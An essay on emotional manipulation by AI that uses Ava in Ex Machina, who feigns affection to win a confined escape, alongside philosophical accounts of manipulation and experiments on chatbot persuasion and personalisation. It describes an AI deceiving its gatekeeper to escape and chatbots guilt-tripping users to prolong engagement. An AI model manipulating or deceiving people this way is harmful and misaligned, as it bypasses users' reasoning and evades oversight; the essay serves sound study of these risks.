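# Emotional Manipulation by AI: Ex Machina and the Evidence

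## What Ava does in Ex Machina, and what counts as manipulation

Emotional manipulation by AI occurs when an artificial system changes what a person believes or does by working on their feelings in a way that bypasses or weakens their reasoning. One of the best-known fictional examples is in *Ex Machina*, a 2014 science-fiction film written and directed by Alex Garland, in which a captive machine named Ava wins a young man's sympathy and uses it to escape. In real life, the concern is mostly about language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, which are trained on text to produce text. People ask chatbots for advice on money, health and love, and some treat one as a friend or partner, so a chatbot that could do even part of what Ava does would have many opportunities to manipulate them.

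A propagandist can use such a system to manipulate other people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses instead on manipulative behaviour that no designer intended, and describes two ways it might arise. Language models learn from human writing, which contains a good deal of manipulation. Many systems also go through reinforcement learning, training in which behaviour that gets a higher score becomes more frequent. Where the score depends on people's approval or attention, manipulating those people may be one way to raise it. Ava fits neither description neatly, because her maker wanted her to manipulate somebody and left the method to her.

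### The plot

Caleb Smith, a programmer at a search-engine company called Blue Book, believes he has won a staff lottery for a week at the remote home of the company's chief executive, Nathan Bateman. Caleb signs a non-disclosure agreement and learns that he will judge Ava in a version of the Turing test. In the usual test, a person converses with a hidden machine, which passes if the person takes it for human. In Nathan's version, Caleb can see that Ava is a robot, and Nathan wants to know whether he will still feel that she is conscious. Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*, an unofficial transcript, divides the meetings between Caleb and Ava into seven sessions.

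In the first session, Ava says little about herself and asks whether Caleb will come back tomorrow. In the second, she complains that he asks all the questions, so he tells her that he is single, has no siblings, and lost both parents in a car crash when he was fifteen. She asks whether Nathan is a good friend. Then the power fails, which shuts off Nathan's cameras, and she tells Caleb that Nathan is not his friend and that he should believe nothing Nathan tells him. When the power returns, she changes the subject to books. That evening Nathan asks what happened during the outage, and Caleb lies and says that nothing did, although Ava had not asked him to.

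In the third session Ava puts on a dress, proposes a date at a busy traffic intersection and tells Caleb she can see in his eyes that he is attracted to her. In the fourth she admits that she causes the power cuts by reversing the current in her charging plates. In the fifth she quizzes him and catches him in small untruths. She asks what will happen to her if she fails his test, and whether anyone tests him and might switch him off. During the next power cut she says that she wants to be with him.

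Nathan then tells Caleb that Ava is one version in a series, and that making the next version will erase her memories. Caleb keeps pouring the drinks. Once Nathan has passed out, Caleb takes his keycard and finds recordings of earlier androids in captivity, one of whom repeatedly asks why Nathan won't let her out. He also changes the lockdown procedure so that a power cut will open the doors instead of sealing them. The next day he tells Ava what Nathan plans to do to her, she begs for his help, and he asks her to cut the power at ten that night. Nathan hears all of this through a battery-powered camera he has planted. He tells Caleb that Ava has used him, but Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors. Ava gets out, and she and Kyoko, a servant who is also an android, kill Nathan. Ava asks Caleb to stay where he is and covers her body with the skin of older models. She then leaves through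 a door that locks behind her with Caleb inside, and flies away in the helicopter that came for him.

The order of events matters for judging what Ava did. Caleb learns from Nathan that she will be erased, and he tells her. By the time she begs him for help, he has already taken the decisive step. The influences on him came earlier: his attachment to her, her warning about Nathan, her question about being switched off, and the recordings, which he found himself.

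### What Garland grants her

Garland gives Ava advantages that no ordinary persuader has. Nathan chose her target in advance. Near the end, Caleb works out that he was picked because his search history showed a decent young man with no family, no girlfriend and a moral compass, and Nathan more or less confirms it. Caleb also asks whether Nathan modelled Ava's face on his pornography searches, and Nathan does not deny it. Caleb is isolated in the house, where he can't use the phone, and his contract forbids him to discuss what he has seen. Ava has a human face and voice, can read expressions well enough to work as a lie detector, and has a week to work on one man. A chatbot, by contrast, is used by whoever opens the app, and that person can close it and ring a friend.

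Nathan meant Ava to try to escape. "Ava was a rat in a maze. And I gave her one way out," he explains. She needed Caleb's help to get out, and Nathan wanted to see whether she would use self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality and empathy to get it. Her manipulation is therefore something her maker was testing for, rather than a wish she developed without his noticing. The test resembles the AI-box game, in which a person playing a confined AI tries to talk a gatekeeper into letting it out, except that Caleb, the gatekeeper, does not know he is playing.

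Much of what moves Caleb is true. Nathan does lie to him, and he has held other machines captive before Ava. He also intends to erase her, so the fear behind her question about being switched off is justified. Her doubtful claims to Caleb are that she wants to be with him and, perhaps, that she had no idea he was there to test her. Nathan deceives Caleb more often than she does. He invents the lottery, and when Caleb sees through it, he flatters him by claiming to have picked him as the best coder in the company. He also tears up one of Ava's drawings in full view of the cameras, partly to distract from his planting of a new camera.

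### Three readings of Ava

Viewers disagree about what Ava thinks and feels. On the bleakest reading, she is strategising throughout. Her timing supports this reading. She criticises Nathan only when the cameras are off, returns to innocent conversation the moment they come back on, and abandons Caleb once he is no longer useful. Nathan himself suggests that she may have pretended to like Caleb because she saw him as a means of escape. Some commentators have linked the film to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about how hard it would be to control an AI that can strategise.

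Others see Ava as a prisoner using the only means she has. The essay that Scraps from the Loft prints with the transcript describes her as an agent of her own liberation, in a house full of discarded female prototypes. Arguing had not helped those prototypes. In the recordings, one asks Nathan a reasonable question and he brushes it off. On this reading, Ava does much the same things as she does when seen as a strategist, but more of the blame falls on Nathan for locking her up.

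Ava may have partly meant the affection she showed Caleb. Midway through the film, Nathan assures him that she is not pretending, and that a crush is natural because Caleb is the first man she has met besides her maker. Nathan has an obvious motive for saying so, because Caleb's suspicion would spoil his experiment. But her wish to watch people at an intersection was real, since she goes to one when she is free. She could have liked Caleb but wanted to escape more. No scene settles whether she liked him, though leaving him behind a locked door is hard to reconcile with much affection.

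The uncertainty matters less when comparing Ava with real systems, because Caleb's side of the story is the same on all three readings, and experiments can measure mostly the human side. The readings do affect whether her conduct counts as manipulation at all.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudging

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Rational persuasion does this by offering reasons and evidence that the person can examine. Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but some influence that falls between the two isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, updated 2026) gives the example of graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body. The pictures may give a smoker no new information and work mainly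 through emotion, yet few people would call them manipulative. Dressing up for a job interview is another example.

Carroll and colleagues use the philosopher Allen Wood's definition of coercion, in which the coercer leaves the target only one acceptable choice. The target's judgement stays intact, and the coercer relies on it, because the threat works only if the target sees that giving in is sensible. Nathan holds Ava by plain force. Ava does not coerce Caleb before the end, and when the last door locks, she is no longer trying to influence his choices.

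Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, since a manipulator can also use true statements. Their example is someone who talks about real, recent plane crashes to keep another person from flying. Ava's warning about Nathan could be this kind of manipulation. Her declaration that she wants to be with Caleb is deception only if she knows it is false.

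The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term "nudge" for subtle, non-coercive influence meant to get people to choose better. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging. So is a surgeon who recommends an operation by quoting a 90% survival rate rather than the equivalent 10% death rate, which would put more patients off. Defenders of nudges argue that because some framing is unavoidable, choosing it on purpose can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but that does not entitle a man to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, every chatbot answer has to have some tone, warm or flat, but that does not make it innocent to choose whichever tone keeps people talking.

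### Hidden influence

The rival accounts of manipulation are easiest to compare using two cases, Ava and a hypothetical companion chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. When a user tells the chatbot she is going to bed, it replies that it will be lonely without her. No human wrote that reply for her, and it is unclear whether anything in the model amounts to an aim.

In an influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Roessler and Susser, 2019) adds that, online, the manipulator also targets and exploits weak points in a person's decision-making. The account explains why manipulation seems worse than open argument, since people cannot resist or discount an influence they do not notice.

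Ava meets only part of this description. Caleb notices the flirting, and after the third session he asks Nathan whether he programmed it, but he doesn't know its purpose. To cover cases like this, several writers require the manipulator's intention to be hidden but allow the influence itself to be visible. In AI research, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering of a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective that the user cannot see. Ava qualifies if she planned to leave alone. The chatbot's sentence qualifies if, for example, the company trained the model to prolong conversations and the user doesn't know it. If the sentence is a chance echo of a novel in the training data, it doesn't meet the definition because there is no hidden objective.

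Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, thinks it is a mistake to define manipulation as hidden influence. He points to the guilt trip, which usually works in full view of its victim. Nagging and peer pressure are counterexamples for the same reason. Hidden influence also isn't always manipulative, because a patient under anaesthetic is unaware of what the nurse is doing, yet the nurse isn't manipulating anyone. Defenders of the definition reply that a person who knows she is being guilted and gives in has acted on a bad reason, but the decision was still hers. That reply seems too quick to me, since people readily call such tactics manipulative, though it does preserve a real distinction between giving in to pressure knowingly and being influenced without knowing it.

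Klenk also gives the best reason for including covertness in the definition. If manipulation can be open, it is hard to say what is wrong with it when the target goes along willingly, and it begins to look like coercion when the target does not. Covertness distinguishes manipulation from coercion. Klenk accepts that rejecting covertness creates this problem, and he offers his own account to solve it.

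Covertness is also hard to judge in practice when the influence comes from software. Carroll and colleagues observe that people may not know how a system decides, how its makers trained it, or even that it is operating, and it is not obvious which kind of ignorance should count. Almost nobody understands a language model, so by a loose standard everything a chatbot writes is covert. Asking users whether they noticed any influence doesn't help much, because the question itself can prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation, which seems about right.

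### Faulty mental states

Robert Noggle's account handles guilt trips much better. In 1996 he proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that acting manipulatively means trying to make someone's mental states miss them. A false belief misses its standard, as does an emotion that does not suit the situation. Attention can go wrong too, when someone dwells on something that matters little to the choice at hand. A guilt trip can be done openly and still count as manipulative, because it produces undeserved or excessive guilt.

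On this account, each of Caleb's states of mind has to be judged separately. His distrust of Nathan is accurate. His pity for a prisoner who faces erasure is fitting, at least if Ava is a being that can lose something. His belief that she wants a life with him is probably false, and if so, the hopes he builds on it are mistaken too. So Ava manipulates him through the romance, but his other reasons for freeing her hold without it. If she is partly sincere, even the romance is weaker evidence of manipulation, and what remains is mostly her betrayal of him at the end. We can't know whether Caleb would have reprogrammed the doors for a prisoner he did not desire. Nathan evidently doubted it, since he designed Ava's face to appeal to him.

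Whether the chatbot manipulates its user depends largely on whose standards apply. Some defenders of this approach say that manipulators try to induce states they themselves regard as faulty. Others say the states must actually be faulty. If the user feels guilty about leaving a program that is not waiting for anyone, her guilt is in fact misplaced, whatever the model represents. But a model with no view of the matter cannot regard her guilt as misplaced, and Noggle's wording requires an attempt. The company that trained the model might have made the attempt, but if it did not intend the effect, there may have been no attempt at all.

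This account has trouble explaining pressure. Emotional blackmail can work on someone who has no faulty beliefs or feelings and just wants the unpleasantness to stop. In a 2025 book, Noggle widens the account to cover mistakes in general. He argues that a person who yields to manipulative pressure acts against her own better judgement, which is a mistake even when no belief is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether pressure works that way. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects the older version of the account but grants that it is the most influential one and handles many standard cases.

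### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's alternative looks at how the manipulator chooses a method. A manipulator influences someone without regard for whether the method reveals any reason for the target to think, feel or act as the manipulator wishes. Klenk first called this carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* calls it indifference, because "carelessness" suggested laziness, which describes a schemer poorly. His example is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They aren't trying to make anyone believe a falsehood, but they didn't choose the story to inform anyone either.

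Klenk's account shows how Ava's warning to Caleb about Nathan could be manipulative even though it was true, which the other accounts miss. The warning is manipulative if she is a strategist who gave it to divide the two men and would have given a false one had that worked better. But if she is a frightened captive who wanted Caleb to know the facts, the same words are honest testimony. We cannot tell which she is from a transcript, because we would need to know what she would have said had the facts been different.

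The account also looks promising for machines, because it does not require an intention to manipulate. We can ask why a system produces the sentences it does, and whether their value as reasons is part of the explanation. If the chatbot tells users it will be lonely, and does so because similar sentences kept earlier users online, then their value as reasons plays no part. But this test may count too much as manipulation. Suppose a model learned to give sound medical advice because human raters scored such advice highly. High scores, rather than reasons as such, explain this advice too. A defender could say that the raters were responding to good reasons, so the scores tracked those reasons indirectly. I think that reply works where raters can check the advice, and gets weaker the less they can check it.

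### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues set out four dimensions on which any definition of manipulation by AI systems has to take a position: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They do not offer another definition themselves.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. Carroll and colleagues define this using a causal influence diagram, a chart of what affects what. The system has an incentive to change some feature of a person, such as her mood, if a path runs from its actions through that feature to its reward. For example, if a chatbot's reward rises with time spent chatting, a plea to stay can make the user feel guilty, which keeps her chatting longer and raises the reward. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because training may never produce it. Manipulative behaviour can also appear without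 any incentive, as in a model that merely imitates manipulative text.

Intent is meant to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They state that this implies nothing about consciousness or moral status and does not relieve designers of responsibility. One test they review, which co-author Hal Ashton adapted from criminal law, holds that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will bring the result about, and benefits from it. If the strategist reading is right, Ava clearly meets these conditions. She could have kept quiet, she can watch Caleb's face, she expects him to help, and she benefits by escaping.

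Foresight is difficult to establish in a chatbot because any picture of the world a language model has is buried in its internal numbers, and researchers cannot simply read off what effect it predicts a sentence will have. They can instead test its behavior by changing which appeals work. For example, they could simulate a user who ignores appeals to loneliness but responds to flattery. A model that switches to flattery, and switches again when flattery fails, is behaving as though it plans around its effect on the user, whereas one that keeps appealing to loneliness is more likely to be repeating a pattern. This also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* adopts this notion of intent so that "purposefully" can apply to software without assuming a human kind of mind.

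Carroll and colleagues tentatively agree with the hidden-influence camp that manipulation is covert. They hold that a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The guilt trip fits badly into that scheme, for the reasons Klenk gives.

Judging whether someone was harmed means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Caleb would clearly have been better off if Ava had left him alone. The user who stays up another hour is a harder case. She may lose sleep, or she may have had a bad day and been glad of the company, so whether she was harmed depends on what we think is good for her. Carroll and colleagues also point out that some apparent manipulation does good. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't get round to opting out. But if we drop harm from the definition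 and count all intentional influence as manipulation, we would have to include software that puts arithmetic exercises in the order from which children learn best.

### Whether manipulation is always wrong

Calling Ava a manipulator does not necessarily condemn her. Most philosophers avoid defining manipulation as wrong, and few hold that it is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. The manipulation may still be regrettable but outweighed by the lives it saves, or there may be nothing wrong with it. Ava, a prisoner facing erasure, could be defended in a similar way if her erasure matters morally, and Nathan set up the test because he could not be sure what she was. This defense justifies her feigned romance with Caleb better than it justifies leaving him locked in.

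None of these accounts is generally accepted, and some philosophers doubt that any single definition can cover everything from flattery to nagging. Anne Barnhill suggests that for practical purposes it is often better to identify the feature of an influence that worries people and ask whether that feature is objectionable. Experimenters, including those at Google DeepMind, do something similar when they count recognisable moves in a chatbot's messages, such as appeals to guilt, and separately measure whether people change their minds. They can measure both without deciding what the model intended.

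### Percentage points and odds ratios

Studies of influence mostly report their results either in percentage points or as relative changes. A difference in percentage points is one percentage minus the other. If 20% of people sign a petition after reading a leaflet and 25% sign it after talking to a chatbot, the chatbot's advantage is five percentage points. In relative terms, the same difference is an increase of a quarter, which sounds much larger.

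An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 doubles those odds to 0.5. Odds are converted back to a chance by dividing them by one plus the odds, and 0.5 ÷ 1.5 is about 33%. An odds ratio of 2 therefore raises a 20% chance to about 33%, rather than doubling it to 40%. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and a ratio below 1 means the outcome was less likely in the first group than in the second.

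The same odds ratio can describe quite different changes, depending on how common the outcome was to begin with:

| Share without the influence | Share at an odds ratio of 2 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2% | 1 |
| 20% | about 33% | 13 |
| 50% | about 67% | 17 |
| 80% | about 89% | 9 |

When an outcome is rare, an odds ratio of 2 means the percentage nearly doubles, but the number of extra people is small. Readers therefore can't tell from an odds ratio how many people changed their minds unless they also know the starting percentage.

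## Reading a person and tailoring the message

Nathan says he taught Ava to read and reproduce expressions by secretly switching on the cameras and microphones in the world's mobile phones and sending the recordings through Blue Book. He also treats search queries as a record of how people think. The recordings are meant to explain how she can spot Caleb's attraction and small lies.

Ava learned to read people from data on millions of strangers, and Nathan built his file on Caleb from Caleb's own searches. A real system could have the general skill or the personal file without the other. To tailor a message, it takes in data about a person, such as typed words, a voice, a face on camera or a record of earlier chats. It then infers a mood, a belief or a personality trait and adjusts its wording to match. Even a correct inference doesn't help a persuader unless the new wording works better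 than the old.

### Faces, voices and heartbeats

Many programs said to recognise emotions are based on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman. He showed photographs of posed faces to people in different cultures, including remote communities in New Guinea, and they matched the faces to emotions far more often than they would have by guessing. Ekman concluded that a few basic emotions have universal expressions.

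Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists challenged that conclusion in a 2019 review. Recognising a posed scowl as anger does not show that angry people scowl. In the evidence they reviewed, angry adults scowl about 30% of the time, and people also scowl when concentrating. A program that labels every scowl as anger would miss most angry people and mislabel some calm ones.

Other researchers reply that expressions are more informative when the setting is known. In 2021 Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that sixteen facial expressions tended to occur in similar settings across the world. These videos are probably the closest real counterpart to Nathan's phone recordings. Like those recordings, they show a face and an occasion but not what the person felt.

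A machine might do better than guessing when it reads one person in a familiar situation, as Ava does with Caleb. Her ability to detect lies is harder to believe. People correctly judge whether a statement is a lie about 54% of the time, and psychologists have found no expression that reliably shows someone is lying.

Voices and bodily signals are ambiguous too. A louder voice or a faster pulse suggests that someone is worked up, but the cause could be anger or delight. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that received such signals without participants being told. The 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset with a heart-rate sensor and eye cameras. Each had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, argued against an opinion the participant held. In two of these, the model received figures for how much the participant's heart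 rate and pupil size had varied during each turn.

Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across the whole study, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without, an odds ratio of 3.2. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, is 1.5 to 6.8.

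Wei and colleagues did not test whether the model read anyone's emotions correctly. The chatbot received the signals together with an instruction to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and in the other conversations it received neither. They did not try the instruction with made-up signals, so the model's manner may explain the gain. When it had the signals, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it didn't. A chatbot that asks fewer questions and asserts more might seem more persuasive regardless of what the signals showed.

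### Emotions and beliefs in text

Most chatbots receive only text from users, and language models do well on written tests of emotional understanding. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five established tests of emotional intelligence. A typical question describes a situation and asks what the person in it probably feels, or how best to handle it. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people.

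These questions give the relevant facts in a few lines, while a user who types "fine, whatever" gives almost none. The scores are good evidence that models have learned how emotions usually work, but weaker evidence that they can identify what a particular stranger is feeling.

Deceiving someone also requires keeping track of what they believe. Ava has to know that Caleb thinks the power cuts are accidents until she tells him otherwise. Psychologists test this ability with false-belief stories. In a typical one, a woman puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, someone else moves it to a cupboard, and the person being tested has to say where she will look for it.

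James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 and about 1,900 people a set of such tests in 2024. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, apparently because it tended not to commit to an answer.

A model can also pass a well-known test because its training data contained many versions of it. Tomer Ullman checked for this in 2023 by altering the stories slightly. In the original version of one story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and a reader should infer that she expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it held chocolate. Newer models may not make that mistake, but altered stories are still a better test than familiar ones.

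### Personality

Psychologists often describe personality using the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that estimated such traits from Facebook likes, the wording of posts, profile pictures, card spending and smartphone sensors.

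Language models can make these estimates without special training, though not very accurately. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook status updates and compared the models' trait scores with the people's own questionnaire answers. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that level, a model would correctly pick which of two strangers scores higher on a trait about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a follow-up study they ran with Moran Cerf, a chatbot steered the conversation towards topics that reveal personality. The correlation rose to about 0.44, which corresponds to picking correctly roughly 65% of the time. Ava does something similar when she turns Caleb's interviews into questions about him.

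Nathan hardly needed to infer personality. A person's searches and messages more or less show whether they have a family or a partner. People who ask a chatbot about a break-up or a debt tell it about the problem directly. Political leaning is also easy to get. Matz and colleagues point out that companies can infer it from online behaviour or buy it from data brokers.

### Advertisements for one kind of person

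Rewording a message for a particular reader used to take a copywriter. Matz and colleagues did it by giving ChatGPT one-line prompts, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". To advertise a weekend in Rome, ChatGPT wrote about nightlife and new friends for extraverts, and about sleeping in and forgetting schedules for people low in conscientiousness. When the researchers supplied a fuller personality profile, ChatGPT tended to address each trait separately instead of combining them, so they gave it only each person's most extreme trait.

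The seven experiments had 1,788 participants in total. In the early experiments, people compared an advertisement written for one end of a personality trait with one written for the other end, and said which worked better on them. In the last experiment, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for 297 people who had already taken a personality test. Those who first saw a tailored advertisement for Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who first saw a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike trainers, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Across all seven experiments, 30 of the 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

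*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a similar pattern with real political advertisements from Facebook. It used a language model to score how well each advertisement's text would appeal to people high in openness. Participants found an advertisement more persuasive when its score was close to their own openness score.

Both sets of results mostly concern how persuasive people said the messages were. In the experiments by Matz and colleagues, tailoring had a less consistent effect on what people said they would pay, and nobody bought anything. The personality traits came from questionnaires. A company that had to guess them from someone's posts would often tailor its advertisement to the wrong personality, which should weaken the effect.

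### Debates with and without personal details

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured how people's opinions changed after a live debate. They recruited 900 people for 600 debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant rated a proposition from 1 to 5, argued for or against it as instructed, and rated it again afterwards. Each ten-minute debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion.

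The opponent was either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more convincing. The comparison group was people debating people without personal details:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
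|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| A person with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

An increase of 81.2% is an odds ratio of 1.81. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal details was therefore more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81 ≈ 0.644). The intervals in the other two rows include zero, so those opponents may have been no more or less persuasive than the comparison group.

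This shows that GPT-4 with personal details beat people who lacked them. GPT-4 might have won without the details too, so testing their effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original article reported a significant difference in that comparison (*P* = 0.04), but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew the result because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and *P* = 0.07. If personal details made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%.

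The correction still describes GPT-4 as using personal information more effectively than people do. That seems too strong when it is uncertain whether the information helped GPT-4 at all. Having the information also barely changed the style of its arguments, as measured by analytical language and emotional tone. If tailoring did help, it was probably through GPT-4's choice of arguments.

### A small gain in a much larger study

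*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's starting opinion, and their written reasons for it, to the model's instructions. The second was to train the model further on conversations paired with this information and nine demographic and political details. In the third, a separate model used the same information to predict which of several possible replies would most persuade the participant, and the chatbot sent that reply.

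Averaged over the three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

An earlier experiment on written political messages found no gain from tailoring them to demographic details. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) warned against reading too much into that result, because they had tried only one model and one way of prompting it. They expected that other methods might work better. The later study tried several and found a small but real gain.

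### Why the results differ

The debate results and the larger study conflict less than it seems from their headline numbers. Salvi and colleagues had about 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, too few to distinguish a small benefit from none. Their corrected interval includes both a modest gain like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found and a much larger one.

The choice of comparison explains some of the gap with the advertising experiments. Showing an extravert one advertisement for extraverts and another for introverts measures the difference between a good fit and a bad one. Comparing a tailored message with a generic one is more useful, because most persuaders would otherwise send a generic message. Matz and colleagues made that comparison only in their last experiment, where tailored messages did better for Rome but not clearly for trainers.

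Conversation may also reduce the value of a profile. Unlike a generic advertisement, a chatbot can tailor its message by answering a person's objections, even if it knows nothing else about them. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, having a conversation instead of reading a message added about three points or more, several times what personalisation added.

There is little evidence that better data would strengthen the weak effect of tailoring. Six demographic facts reveal little about why someone holds an opinion, but Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own reasons and still gained less than a point. Perhaps people differ less in what convinces them about politics than believers in microtargeting assume. If the same facts persuade most listeners, tailoring can add little. Choosing a phone or a holiday depends more on taste, so personality may matter more there.

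Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) likewise suggest in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that some of the conflict comes from different definitions and methods of personalisation. Pooling studies has not yet shown which differences matter. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies that compared models with human persuaders in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. The model, the design of the conversation and the topic together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but none of the three factors had a significant effect alone. With only twelve results, a combination of several factors can fit the data well by chance.

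Nathan used Caleb's data mainly to pick him, and none of these experiments tests that use. Researchers assign people to conditions at random so that the groups will be alike. A manipulator can instead search a large population for lonely or trusting people and target only them. Personal data could be useful for that even if it does little to improve the wording of a message.

### Chatbots that remember

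Ava can build on what Caleb told her in earlier sessions. Many chatbots now keep notes on their users between conversations. To study the effect, in *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a description drawn from a long survey about the participant's life and personality, and a control group's started afresh each day.

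Repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information, and the effects varied with the method. The chatbots gave advice and had no assigned opinion to promote, so the study shows more about how memory changes a relationship than about how it changes persuasion.

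A persuader could use memory more deliberately. *MERIT* (2026) describes a design for a sales-like agent that talks to the same person over several years. The agent stores what they discussed, how trusting and receptive the person seems, which strategies have worked and what concessions the person has made, then uses this record to write its next reply. Such a record may not make real people easier to persuade, since other kinds of personal data have produced only small gains.

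The five-day study may also understate what a less careful company's chatbot would do. In a trial run with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation. Before the main study, they changed the model's instructions in all three groups to prevent this.

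## How well AI persuades in conversation, and why

Conversations with language models shift people's opinions even when the messages aren't tailored to them, and tailoring adds only a little to the effect. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants rate their agreement with a statement, usually a political proposal, from 0 to 100. They then exchange typed messages with a model that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and rate the statement again.

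People often answer a question slightly differently the second time, so a changed rating alone does not show persuasion. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a control group, who either skip the persuasive conversation or chat with a model about something neutral. If the group that had the persuasive conversation ends at 60 on average and the control group at 51, the effect is nine points on the agreement scale. This does not mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides, because everybody may have moved a little or a few people may have moved a long way.

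### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The large UK experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* followed this pattern. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues, balanced between left and right, with one of 19 models. They could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns, or about nine minutes. The average chatbot moved people by roughly nine points, and by about 15 among those who initially disagreed with its position.

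The researchers then compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change to the chatbot | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a bare instruction to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

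The benefit of size was clearest among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. They found no reliable benefit among commercial models, which each company finishes training by its own methods. How a company finishes training a model can matter more than the model's size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which probably took the same amount of computation to build, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a model built with a hundred times the computation of today's largest.

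The instructions were based on theories of persuasion. Some models told stories, and others appealed to what most people think. The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods did worse than that basic instruction. Moral reframing ties a proposal to the listener's own values, and in deep canvassing the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. Deep canvassing is probably the closest of these methods to what Ava does when she questions Caleb about his life.

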